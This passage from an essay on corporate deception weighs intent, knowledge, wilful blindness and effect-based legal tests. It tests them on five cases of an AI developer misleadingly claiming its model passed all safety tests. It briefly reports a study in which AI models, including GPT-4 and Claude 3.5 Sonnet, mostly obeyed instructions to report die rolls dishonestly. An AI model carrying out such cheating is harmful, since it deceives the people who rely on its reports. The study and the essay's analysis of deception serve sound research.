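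Gordon said a system may develop organically as a practice. Edelman described the systems in question as built with the authority of senior people. Bant objects to limiting the idea this way, because executives could then plead ignorance of a practice that the company's training and bonuses kept going.

Commentators disagree about how much the case decided. *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, reported that the High Court had found that corporations think and act directly through their systems. The legal magazine LSJ said more cautiously that courts can attribute intentions to a company from its systems "in an appropriate case". The cautious reading is safer, and Bant herself describes the endorsement as partial. She also cites, for comparison, a later High Court tax case from the same year, *Automotive Invest*, in which Edelman, Steward and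 Gleeson discussed companies' states of mind. She does this, for example, when arguing that courts construct a company's state of mind from its conduct, whereas they infer a human being's.

The case was also about unconscionable conduct, which is a different wrong from deceit. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore's summary, *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, it does not matter whether a company intended a risk to materialise if the system it set up made the risk foreseeable and the risk then materialised. So the regulator could win without showing that the college wanted unsuitable students, whereas someone claiming that a company intended to deceive would have to prove more.

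### Purposes and side effects

The main objection to systems intentionality is that a routine can produce false beliefs without that being its purpose. A heart reliably makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood. Similarly, the developer's shortened weekly report reliably gave the press office too favourable a picture, but perhaps its purpose was only to save people reading time.

Bant would begin her reply with her distinction between general and specific intention, since she does not claim that a company intends everything its systems cause. She also has reason to be suspicious of excuses. In the abstract of her chapter *Corporate Evil*, she criticises companies for explaining away even repeated wrongdoing as "a problem with the system" or an "administrative error". But she also calls systems inherently purposive there, as Gordon did in the High Court. This is true only of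 what a system is for, and it does not establish that a particular effect is part of that purpose.

The cake example obscures this difficulty because a cook can see the pancakes in the pan, while a developer that publishes a misleading sentence does not see the belief it creates in readers' heads. Running a routine successfully may show that the company knows the steps, but not that it knows what readers conclude from the result. Requiring the company to prove that it made a mistake may be a fair rule for a court, but a company that cannot prove this may still have made one.

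The test for a person's plan can also help show whether misleading people is a routine's purpose or a side effect. It asks whether the routine would still be worth running if readers understood everything. A shorter weekly report saves the same time whether or not the public knows about failed tests, but a rule that staff must never mention a first attempt to customers has little point unless customers would care.

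Which mistakes the company fixes can also be evidence of its intent. Suppose it corrects errors within a day when they make its models look worse, but leaves them for months when they make its models look better. Inattention alone would not produce that pattern, because the company has a working system for finding and correcting errors and is not using it on the flattering ones.

The company's response after someone points out the problem is even stronger evidence. If customers write that they misunderstood the safety claims, and the company answers their letters but changes neither the wording nor the weekly report, it knows about the false belief and deals with the complaints without correcting it. If it then rewards the staff whose misleading claims sell best, it is hard to describe the false belief as a side effect.

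By then, however, somebody in the company will usually know that the claims mislead people. Someone read the letters, and someone designed the bonuses. The group-intent view is still useful, because each of these employees may have handled only a small piece of the business without wanting customers to be misled. But in practice the view is unlikely to apply to a company where nobody had any idea that anyone was being misled. In the case of the shortened report, as long as nobody noticed the pattern, it seems right to say that the developer misled people through bad organisation.

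### The five cases on this view

The five descriptions cover one post on one website. They leave out how the company behaves on other occasions, which is much of the evidence needed to apply the group-intent view.

In Case A the press officer certainly deceived readers. On this view, the company did too if her post was in keeping with how it does things, for instance if it had praised her for similar posts. But if she broke its rules on accuracy, and it corrected the page and disciplined her when it found out, then the company did not intend the deception. On the personal-intent view, the company deceived readers either way, because she had authority to write the post.

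In Case B the writer foresaw the false belief but did not aim to cause it, and one hurried sentence is weak evidence of the company's aims. But if the company always gives her an hour to write these posts and a stock of flattering sentences to choose from, and keeps doing so after complaints, then it arguably did aim to cause the false belief, even though she only expected it.

Hormio's and Bant's accounts can give different answers in Case C. The engineer's job was to know about the tests. If his results went into the reports that the company relies on, the post conflicted with what the company knew on Hormio's account, which counts strongly against its honesty. For Bant, more depends on why the company's routines let the post stand. The engineer's silence is part of how the company works if engineers have learned that correcting the marketing department damages their careers, but not if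 he just forgot to send an email.

Nobody in Case D could have seen that the post was misleading, and a single failure to share information does not show that the company meant to deceive. It would have intended to deceive only if it had kept the two engineers' information apart because of what the combined information would reveal.

In Case E the company did not intend to deceive anyone when it published the post. Its response a month later is the best evidence of its intent from then on. French argued in 1984 that how a company adjusts after a harm it did not intend affects its responsibility for that harm. Bant treats a failure to correct an error as a sign of what a company wants. If the company has a procedure for correcting its website, uses it for wrong prices, and decides that the safety claim can stay, then from that point it intends readers to go on believing something false. If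 the page is one of hundreds that nobody maintains, leaving it up shows neglect rather than an intent to deceive.

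## The view that knowing is enough

In Case B, the press officer expected her sentence to mislead readers but was not trying to fool them. Neither view so far gives a satisfying answer about this case. On the personal-intent view, the sentence does not count as deception by the company, and the same is true on the group-intent view unless there is more evidence about how the company usually works. On the knowledge view, it does count as deception, whatever her motive or the company's habits, because she spoke for the company and knew what readers would think.

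When a company has one informed speaker, the disagreement comes down to whether foreseeing a false belief is as bad as aiming at it.

### The complaint John would make

Mary answered John's question about Valentino with a true remark about mononucleosis because she wanted to mislead him. Suppose instead that she does not care what he believes. She is late for work and says the first thing that comes into her head, realising as she speaks that he will take it for a no. John ends up with the same false belief, and when he hears about the date he has the same complaint, that he asked her, she knew the answer, and she let him leave with the wrong one. Learning that she had not intended to mislead him would be little consolation.

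She could also have prevented the false belief by adding one sentence. A false belief is usually easier to prevent when the speaker only foresees it, because none of her plans depends on it. To be honest with readers, the press officer in Case A would have to give up what she wanted, while the one in Case B would need perhaps ten minutes.

Courts often treat a person as intending a result if he knew it was practically certain. In the American case *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a garden chair just as a woman was about to sit on it, and she broke her hip. Battery requires intent, and the trial judge had found that the boy did not mean to hurt her. The Supreme Court of Washington held that he could still be liable if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords allowed English juries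 in murder trials to find intent on similar grounds. A rule in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* is closer to the developer's case. Under that rule, a person who makes a fraudulent misrepresentation is liable to those he "intends or has reason to expect" to rely on it.

These rules suggest that lawyers often see little difference in blame between causing a result knowingly and causing it on purpose. But courts also have a practical reason for the rules, since a defendant can nearly always claim that he had a different aim. Some crimes, such as treason, still require purpose.

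### Bombers, teachers and side effects

The main philosophical case for distinguishing intended harm from foreseen harm is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. It holds that an act with a bad effect can be permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent does not aim at the bad effect as an end or a means, and the good effect is important enough to outweigh the bad one. Suppose one pilot bombs a weapons factory, expecting to kill people who live beside it, and another bombs those people's homes to terrify the population. According to the doctrine, the first pilot may be justified and the second is not, even if they kill the same number of people.

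The false belief in Case B is a side effect in this sense, but someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect can still condemn the press officer. The doctrine excuses people who cannot achieve something important without also causing harm, and she could have met her deadline by writing "The model passed all our safety tests, two of them after we made them easier."

Suppose a health agency announces that a vaccine is 90 per cent effective, knowing from surveys that many people will take this to mean that one in ten vaccinated people will fall ill. The agency prints an explanation underneath and cannot find a short sentence that fewer people would misread. Few people would call the announcement deceitful, even though the agency foresees that many readers will form a false belief.

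Teachers also often say things they know will mislead. A science teacher tells a class of twelve-year-olds that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. She knows that this is wrong in several ways and that the pupils will picture little balls on tracks, but she wants to give them a first step towards the real theory. If a colleague gave the same lesson to make the class fail somebody else's exam, we would call that deception, although the pupils would have learned the same thing. Critics of the knowledge view conclude that deception depends on motive.

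A defender of this view can answer that knowing is enough unless the speaker has a justification that the audience could accept. Pupils and parents understand that school science is simplified, and an honest teacher will say so if a pupil asks whether electrons really orbit the nucleus. Readers of the developer's post would not accept saving a press officer ten minutes as a reason for leaving them with a false belief about safety. In the case of the malicious colleague, a defender can accept that aiming at a false belief is also enough.

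Deciding which false beliefs should count is harder. Nearly every statement leaves somebody with some mistaken idea, and a speaker who understands her audience can predict many of these. If any foreseen error made a statement deceptive, the better a company understood its customers, the more often it would deceive them. So the view needs to be limited to errors about something the audience cares about and is relying on the statement to learn. Readers of the developer's post wanted to know whether the model had met the company's standard, and they came away with the wrong answer.

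### Whether people call a foreseen harm intentional

For *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other story is almost word for word the same, except that the programme helps the environment.

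Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally, although he was equally indifferent in both stories. Knobe got a similar result from 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order put soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he had intentionally put them there. When it took them out of danger, 30% said he had intentionally done that. Across both experiments, people rated the blame deserved for harm at an average of 4.8 out of 6, and the praise deserved for helping at 1.4.

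If people judge causing false beliefs as they judge causing pollution, most would say that the press officer in Case B misled her readers intentionally. But Knobe did not ask anyone about misleading statements. One can also say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but did not intend to harm it, and the traditional definition of deception is about what the speaker intends.

A deeper problem is that if people call the harm intentional partly because they already blame the chairman, their answers cannot show that he deserves the blame. The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suspected something like this. In his reply, Knobe noted that they did not dispute his claim about how people talk. A review article, *The Knobe Effect*, sorts later explanations by whether they refer to our concept of intentional action. Knobe also wrote that ordinary language is not "a court of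 final appeal", and that people might call side effects intentional when they are not.

Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, replaced the chairman with a board. In their first experiment, 96.8% of participants agreed that the board had harmed the environment intentionally, and about 21% agreed that it had helped intentionally. They then told 102 new participants that every board member had personally opposed the programme and tried to stop it, but that the company's interests had prevailed. Of those who read about the harm, 76% still said that the board had caused it intentionally, compared with 23% of those who read about the benefit. When the story mentioned only a company called ACME and none of its people, the figures were 87.2% for the harm and 43.8% for the benefit.

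So most of these participants said that a group intentionally caused a harm that none of its members wanted. This fits both the knowledge view and the group-intent view. But another of the experiments gives a reason for caution. Michael and Szigeti told 411 people about a board of three named directors whose personal opinions could not affect the decision. Whether the directors had supported or opposed the programme made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the board. Participants gave lower ratings for the directors' own intentions when the directors had opposed the programme, but only about 5 instead of 6 on a scale of 0 to 8, averaged over harm and benefit. It is hard to see how a director who fought a programme and had no influence over it could have intentionally caused its effects. Some participants may have been expressing disapproval, or may not have separated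 the board from its members. Michael and Szigeti acknowledge that ordinary people may be wrong about groups.

### When a speaker resists correction

One definition, proposed in an online debate about honesty, places less weight on what the speaker was thinking. Under this definition, a statement is deceptive if it causes listeners to make less accurate predictions, the speaker knew enough to avoid this, and attempts to correct the error will meet with resistance.

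The definition handles the case of the science teacher well, because her pupils can predict more about atoms after the lesson than before. It is harder to apply to the developer. A reader who had assumed that new models fail a quarter of their safety tests might predict this one's behaviour better after reading the post, even though she now believes something false about its results. Whether her predictions have become less accurate depends on whether the baseline is what she thought before or what she would have thought after reading an honest post. For deception, the honest post seems the better baseline.

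The condition about resistance is meant to exclude simple mistakes. A person can know enough to avoid an error without realising that she is making it. Anybody who can multiply 3 by 19 knows enough to avoid saying that 57 is prime, but people say such things when they are not paying attention, and take them back as soon as somebody objects. Someone who resists correction has more at stake in the claim than a slip would explain.

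This condition also covers people who have convinced themselves that their claims are true. A founder might sincerely believe that his product is safe because he stopped reading complaints a year ago, and lose his temper when an employee mentions them. He may not know that he is misleading customers, but part of him is protecting the claim from contrary evidence. A test based only on what he knew would miss this.

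But requiring resistance to correction would exclude too many cases of deception. A swindler who takes his customers' money and then admits everything to the first person who asks has not resisted correction, but he has certainly deceived them. Similarly, the press officer in Case B might fix the page within an hour if a reader wrote in. That would be to her credit, but it would not change what she had done to the people who had already read it.

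Resistance to correction can also come from honest conviction. A scientist who has misread her own data may defend her result for years against critics who are right. In one sense she had the knowledge to avoid the error, since all the data were on her computer, and she resists correction, but calling her a deceiver seems wrong. An organisation may also be slow to correct a claim only because two departments have to approve the correction.

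It seems better to treat resistance as evidence about the speaker's state of mind, like a run of errors that all favour her, and sometimes as a further wrong. A challenge also changes what the speaker knows. Once a reader has told the press officer how people understand the post, the officer can no longer say that the misunderstanding never occurred to her. If she then leaves the wording alone, every later reader is misled with her knowledge.

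### Speaking without knowing

Suppose now that the press officer has not seen the test results. Earlier models usually passed every test. She realises that this one might not have, but she writes "The model passed all our safety tests" without asking anyone. She is reckless, but she does not know that the post will mislead readers about the tests, so on a strict reading of the knowledge view she has not deceived them.

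There is a good reason to extend the view to the press officer. When a company says that a model passed its tests, readers assume that the writer had some basis for saying so, and they trust the claim for that reason. She knows that she has none. Even if the model did pass, she is knowingly giving readers a false belief about her grounds for the claim. This may be why Lord Herschell's test for fraud in the tramway case covered indifference to the truth as well as knowledge that a claim is false.

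The same reasoning does not apply to negligence. The hospital clerk who copied last year's waiting time also gave patients a false belief about his grounds for the figure, but he did not know he was doing so, so the argument from fairness still applies to him.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described indifference to truth in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986). A liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose and does not care whether it is true. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who talks about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, and is not trying to deceive anyone about American history. Frankfurt held that a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, since he hides that the truth of his words does not matter to him.

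How far an unchecked claim deceives people depends on what they expect. Few readers assume that the writer of "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" checked anything first, so the slogan misleads few of them about her grounds for it. But a sentence about test results reads like a report, and if she writes it without checking, she misleads readers who think she is telling them what happened.

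### Choosing not to find out

Some people deliberately avoid learning facts that would make their statements dishonest. American courts call this wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court defined in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French appliance maker, held an American patent on a deep fryer with a cool outer surface. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then asked an American lawyer whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent and gave a favourable opinion.

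The court held that Pentalpha could be liable for inducing others to infringe the patent only if it knew about the infringement, but that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Ignoring a known risk is not enough. The court upheld the verdict against Pentalpha, partly because its president knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no American patent markings, and because the court could see no innocent reason for keeping the copying from the lawyer.

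The lawyer was much like a press officer who gets a list of forty passed tests from a manager who has removed the failures. He said what he believed, and his client could point to his opinion. A manager who arranges this because he strongly suspects bad results would meet both conditions. An executive who suspects the same thing but leaves the test report unopened might not, because it is unclear whether failing to read something is a deliberate action. If she then assures the public herself that the model passed, she is at least reckless, so the extended knowledge view still covers her.

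People often leave such reports unopened. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had one player choose between two payments for herself and a stranger. In the basic game, she could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or they could get $5 each. The philosopher Kai Spiekermann (2013) reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 74% chose the equal split. In another version, there was a 50% chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, so that taking $6 was better for both. The player could find out for free by clicking a button.

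Forty-four per cent of players did not click, and 86% of them took the $6. Among players who clicked and found that the $6 would cost the stranger money, only 25% took it. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people share fairly in the basic game mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Later studies found a similar overall rate of ignorance. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) reported that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant across 14 studies, although the rate in single studies ranged from 16% to 73%.

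Not all of these people were looking for an excuse. Grossman and Hua note that inattention may explain a sizeable part of the ignorance, and that in one experiment ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to look. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, 22.5% stayed ignorant when dividing money between themselves and a charity, and nearly as many (20.4%) did when their own money was not at stake. Few of the players would meet the Supreme Court's conditions, since a 50% chance is hardly a high probability and they could stay ignorant by doing nothing.

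The game does show that an organisation should not expect its staff to look for bad news just because looking is easy. The economist James Konow gives the example of formerly prudent lenders who, before the financial crisis of 2007–08, chose not to document applicants' incomes. Spiekermann argues that people have a duty to find out facts when they easily can and when doing so would help them to act better. A lender or press officer who breaks that duty is at fault, but the fault may be laziness. Whether it is deceit depends on what she suspected and what she then told people.

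### Getting a false statement without asking for one

A manager can also stay ignorant by leaving the details to somebody else. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten private die rolls, and paid them one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing a rule for what it should report after each number, choosing a set of examples to train it on, or turning a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

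About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The figure fell to about 75% for people who wrote rules, 50% for those who chose training examples and 15% for those who used the dial. A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results. The dial figure is harder to interpret because Köbis and colleagues counted only the setting at the accuracy end as honest, and every setting between that and full profit as partial cheating. Someone who left the dial near the middle without much thought would count as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when they compared the size of the reported rolls instead.

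The likely explanation is that people found it easier to ask for profit than to write "if the die shows 1, report 6". In an organisation, the equivalent of the dial is a chief executive who tells the press office to make the launch a success and leaves the wording to them. She has not asked for a false statement and does not know what the press office will write. On the extended knowledge view, what matters is whether she realised that her instruction was likely to produce misleading claims. The experiment cannot settle that, because it measured how people's requests changed with the method they used to make them, and an easier method does not make a dishonest request honest.

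Köbis and colleagues also had people write plain-language instructions for human assistants and for AI models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the instructions called for full cheating, the models overwhelmingly obeyed, but about half the human assistants refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. Staff who refuse to write a misleading sentence protect readers and also tell the executive what she was asking for, so she can no longer claim that she did not know.

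### Which of the five speakers knew

Case A is deception on both the knowledge view and the personal-intent view, because the press officer knew readers would get the wrong idea and wanted them to.

Case B also counts as deception under this view, and that is its main advantage. The press officer knew her sentence would mislead readers about something important to them, and she had no reason for using it that they could accept.

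In Case C, the press officer did not know about the failures when she made the claim, and the engineer who knew about them said nothing. If she had avoided asking because she suspected failures, her recklessness would be enough for deception. If she had good grounds for the claim, such as a test team report that looked complete, she did not deceive anyone. The company might still have done so if the engineer's knowledge counts as its own, or if his silence was deceptive, but the knowledge view does not settle either point.

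Nobody in Case D knew that the post was misleading, so there was no deception unless the company counts as knowing what the two engineers knew between them.

Case E also involved no deception when the post went up, because everyone believed it. Once the truth came out, anyone in charge of the page who decided to leave the post up knew that it would mislead new readers. If keeping a statement on a website counts as continuing to make it, the company deceived those readers from then on, whether it wanted to protect sales or was just too lazy to change the page. If the people who learned the truth had forgotten that the page existed, they did not know that it was still misleading anyone, and the company was only negligent.

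## The view that only the effect on the audience matters

A customer who reads the developer's post cannot know what the press officer was thinking when she wrote it. On the effect view, this does not matter, because judging the post requires looking only at the claim and how reasonable readers would take it. Consumer law in the United States and Australia works roughly this way.

### The Federal Trade Commission's test

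The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) drew a test for deception from its past cases. To count as deceptive, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what those consumers choose or do. Two commissioners dissented, but the FTC (2016) later restated the same test.

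Because the claim only has to be likely to mislead, the FTC does not need to find anyone who was misled. It considers the overall impression, including what the words imply. The label on Listerine mouthwash put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a line about colds and sore throats, and the FTC held that together they implied that Listerine could prevent and cure colds. Fine print may not correct a false headline, since reasonable people often read only the headline. The developer therefore could not count on a link to a long report that mentioned the retest.

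The reasonableness requirement protects sellers from odd misreadings. In a 1963 decision, the FTC remarked that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that selling American pastry under that name is not deception. The FTC also generally ignores obvious exaggeration, though it did object to a television aerial advertised as an "electronic miracle". However, a reading can be reasonable without being the most common one. A claim is deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, and a seller whose claim has one true meaning and one false one is liable for the false one. The FTC also considers the audience, so it would judge a supposed cure marketed to dying patients by its effect on them, and a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know.

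Materiality would be easy to show in the developer's case. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, because companies rarely advertise facts they think nobody cares about. It also presumes that claims about health and safety are material.

None of the three requirements concerns intent. According to the published summary of *Beneficial Corp. v. FTC* (1976), a case about a company that advertised an "Instant Tax Refund", intent to deceive is not an element of the charge. Intent can still serve as evidence. If a seller meant buyers to read a claim in a certain way, the FTC presumes that this reading is reasonable and infers that it is material.

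The FTC also counts an advertisement as deceptive if the advertiser has no reasonable basis for its claims, because buyers assume that an advertiser has grounds for a factual claim. The result is similar under the knowledge view for a press officer who realises that she has no grounds for her claim, but the FTC's rule applies even if the advertiser does not realise this.

### Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law

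Section 18, which the reference website Australian Competition Law reproduces, forbids conduct in trade or commerce that is "misleading or deceptive or is likely to mislead or deceive", and does not mention materiality. Dan Svantesson's textbook chapter *Misleading or deceptive conduct and conduct likely to mislead or deceive* (CAUL OER Collective, 2022) explains how the courts read the section. To mislead people is to lead them into error, and merely confusing them is not enough. Svantesson suggests the difference is that a confused person has not made up her mind. "Likely" means that there is a real chance of error, even if it is below 50%.

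In a 1978 case about two building information centres in Sydney, Justice Stephen noted that a literally true statement can still mislead, and wrote, "If the consequence is deception, that suffices to make the conduct deceptive". As in America, proof of intent is not required, though it makes it easier to show that the conduct was misleading.

Even under this rule, it matters whose statement it is. Australia's consumer regulator sued Google for displaying paid links in which advertisers had made misleading claims. The High Court of Australia ruled for Google in 2013 because the company had displayed the claims without adopting or endorsing them. So the effect view still needs something like Ludwig's account of when a spokesperson's words count as the company's.

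### Reasons for leaving out the speaker's mind

The simplest reason for this view is that the rule against deception exists to protect listeners, who suffer the same loss whatever the speaker knew or intended. In *FTC v. Standard Education Society* (1937), the US Supreme Court held that citizens have no duty to suspect the honesty of people they do business with, and that laws protect "the trusting as well as the suspicious".

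An outsider can also apply the rule. A regulator can read the developer's post and survey its customers without obtaining internal emails. Two outsiders may still disagree, however. In a study of how to audit AI systems for deception, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, had AI models judge the same 120 conversations by the same written criteria. One judge found 80% of the conversations acceptable, and another found 95% acceptable. Two judges whose totals were only two points apart disagreed about 26 of the conversations. The study used AI judges reading chats rather than customers reading an announcement, but the result of a customer survey would also depend on its questions and on how many wrong answers count as too many.

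The rule also makes the speaker responsible for checking its claims. The developer can check one sentence with far less effort than thousands of readers can, and under the rule it gains nothing by keeping its press officer ignorant.

Judging claims by their effect also benefits careful competitors, as *Federal Trade Commission v. Algoma Lumber Co* (1934) illustrates. From about 1880, sawmills on the Pacific coast sold a yellow pine as "California white pine". Real white pine was more durable and more expensive. The name caused little trouble while sales were local, but when the wood reached eastern markets, builders and architects bought it thinking it was white pine. Dealers who delivered real white pine lost business to those who supplied the yellow pine. Many producers gave up the name, but others refused, arguing that the industry had chosen it more than thirty years earlier without meaning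 to defraud anyone.

Justice Cardozo, writing for the Supreme Court, was willing to assume this was true but still ruled against them. He added that the substitution would have been wrong even if the two woods had been equally good, because buyers are entitled to get what they choose.

### Signals that mislead without a mind

Biologists also have reason to leave out intention, because fireflies and butterflies mislead predators and prey but are too simple to want another animal to believe anything. In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms defined deception in a way that covers these animals. His definition uses sender-receiver games, which the philosopher David Lewis had introduced in 1969. In these games, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who has not seen the state decides what to do.

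As Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. He counts misinformation as deception if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 models a firm releases are safe. The firm says "safe" about all of these and about half of the unsafe ones, and it admits the problem with the other ten. It therefore says "safe" 90 times and is right 80 times. For a customer who knows this record, hearing "safe" raises the probability that the model is safe from 0.8 to

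(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.89.

If the model is actually unsafe, the signal has moved her further from the truth, because the probability she gives to its being unsafe has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.11. Suppose she buys a model only when she is at least 85% sure it is safe. She would not have bought this one without the firm's statement, but now she does. The firm gains a sale, and she gets a model she would have refused if she had known the truth.

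This meets Skyrms's conditions, and the calculation doesn't involve intention. The numbers are the same whether somebody at the firm decides each time to hide the bad news or half of the failed tests never reach the press office.

The false statements work only because the firm is honest about some of its unsafe models. If it called every model safe, a customer who knew this would still put the chance that a model is safe at 0.8 and would buy nothing. With these figures, the firm can call about 70% of its unsafe models safe before she stops buying. A customer who trusted the firm completely would be easier to fool, since she would be certain that any model it called safe was safe.

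Fallis and Peter Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits its sender, but they think his formula is too broad. In one of their examples, a female animal is equally likely to be any of three types, and a male who receives her signal can rule out only one of the two false types. The probability he gives to her true type therefore rises from a third to a half, but so does the probability he gives to the remaining false type. He then agrees to mate in a place that suits her better than him, and Skyrms's formula counts the signal as deceptive. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, objects that signals like this leave the receiver less well informed than he could have been, but do not mislead him. This objection does not apply to the firm, because its customer ends up further from the truth than she started.

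The requirement that the sender benefit is used instead of intention to exclude accidents. Fallis and Peter Lewis argue that if misleading signals benefit the sender, something such as natural selection will reinforce them, so it is no accident that they continue. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar requirement to distinguish deception by AI systems from hallucination, in which a system produces false or meaningless text but gains nothing from anyone's response to it. Its definition still refers to mental states, however, because one condition compares the receiver's beliefs with the sender's.

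On the signalling account, the hospital clerk's wrong waiting time is not deception, because it was a single mistake and the hospital gained nothing that would lead to more of them. The developer's shortened weekly report is harder to classify. If the report survived because of the extra sales, its rosy claims are deceptive on this account, even if nobody noticed the connection. If the company would have kept the report anyway to save reading time, the extra sales were a coincidence and the claims are not deceptive. Applying the account therefore requires finding out why a practice continued, which is often no easier for an outsider to see than an intention.

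### What readers would believe with better information

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also drops the requirement that the sender benefit. He proposes that a statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs away from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have seen all the available information on the question and had enough time to think about it. Tarsney designed this definition for text written by AI systems, because it is controversial whether such systems have beliefs or intentions, and their statements can do harm either way.

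Tarsney compares people's beliefs with what they would endorse, rather than with the truth, because he does not want to allow deceiving people for their own good. A system that hid the side effects of vaccines so that people would correctly believe vaccines are generally safe might make their beliefs more accurate. But if those people would reach a different view after seeing all the evidence, the system has still deceived them under his definition.

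The definition would let a company avoid the charge of deception by keeping its evidence secret. Tarsney uses "available" information to mean what is available to humanity as a whole, such as records on the public internet. The developer's failed tests are in its own files, so a reader who studied everything in public would still conclude that the model had passed. The post would therefore not count as deceptive until the test results became public. The obvious fix is to count information that the speaker's organisation holds as available too.

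With that repair, one could test a post by showing it to one group of readers and the full test record to another, then comparing what the two groups believe. Tarsney thinks testing AI systems this way on a large scale is unrealistic, since each system would take thousands of hours of work. The method would be more practical for a company's main safety claims, which are few. The FTC already accepts surveys and tests of advertising copy as evidence of what consumers understand.

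### Whose reading counts

All these tests depend on who the audience is. A software engineer may take "The model passed all our safety tests" to describe the final results, since teams often fix a fault and test again. Most other readers will think that the model passed the first time. The FTC can count this second group as at least a significant minority, but it doesn't specify what percentage is significant. Australian courts have had similar trouble. *The target audience test for misleading or deceptive conduct in Australian law* (Pearce, 2023) says it is still unclear after five decades whether they should consider one imaginary representative of the audience or all of its ordinary and reasonable members.

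"Reasonable" also cannot just mean "common". Many people misread the health agency's announcement about a vaccine, although the agency could not find clearer words. If their reading was reasonable, the agency may count as a deceiver under the effect view. If it was not, that must be partly because the agency had done all one could ask of it, so the judgement depends on the speaker's conduct as well as the effect on the audience.

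This vagueness is a problem in borderline cases, but it does not help the developer much. Few people would call it foolish to take "passed all our safety tests" to mean that the model met the standard the company originally set.

### Correcting without blaming

The more serious objection is about fairness. The hospital clerk's wrong waiting time could easily affect where patients go for treatment, so it meets all three of the FTC's requirements and, under the effect view, the hospital counts as a deceiver.

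Defenders can reply that the duty to correct a claim is separate from blame for making it. The hospital should correct the figure as soon as it can, because patients are relying on it. Whether anyone deserves blame depends on what people at the hospital knew and intended. Cardozo made much the same distinction in the lumber case, writing that innocent motives did not free the sawmills from the duty to change the name, and that competition can be unfair without being fraud in the legal sense.

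He also showed how an innocent claim can lead to blame later, writing that there is "a kind of fraud" in "clinging to a benefit which is the product of misrepresentation, however innocently made". The hospital did nothing dishonest when it published the wrong figure, but it is no longer innocent if it learns of the error and leaves the figure up because short waits attract patients.

This reply makes the effect view much more plausible as a rule about correction, but it weakens the case for using the word "deceptive". In 1982, Australia's Chief Justice Gibbs remarked that "deceptive" alone might suggest craft or overreaching, but that "misleading" does not suggest this and seems to make "deceptive" redundant. Hobart Legal, a community legal service, tells readers that deceptive conduct requires an intention to deceive and misleading conduct does not. Svantesson suggests a similar distinction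 but says that no court has adopted it.

"Misleading" is a better word than "deceptive" when the evidence concerns only a claim's effect on its audience, and a regulator can order the same correction under either name. Even if "deceptive" is now a technical term in American law, and one that companies take more seriously, most people who read a regulator's finding are not lawyers. Many will conclude from the word that somebody set out to fool them. If nobody did, the regulator's announcement is itself likely to mislead a reasonable audience about something that matters to them.

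### One answer for all five cases

On the effect view, the developer's post was deceptive in all five cases from the day it went up. The words and the readers were the same in each case, the false belief was reasonable to form, and some people chose the model partly because of it.

So it does not matter why the engineer in Case C said nothing, or whether the two engineers' knowledge in Case D adds up to something the company knew. In Case E, the claim was already deceptive while everyone in the company believed it. It was still deceptive for each new reader after the truth came out, even if nobody remembered the page. Cardozo took the same approach to the sawmills' old trade name, writing that "with every new transaction, there is a repetition of the wrong".

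The signalling account does not give a single answer, because the descriptions omit whether the company regularly publishes such claims and whether the extra sales cause the claims to continue. Case E looks least like deception at first, because a stray software update caused the error.

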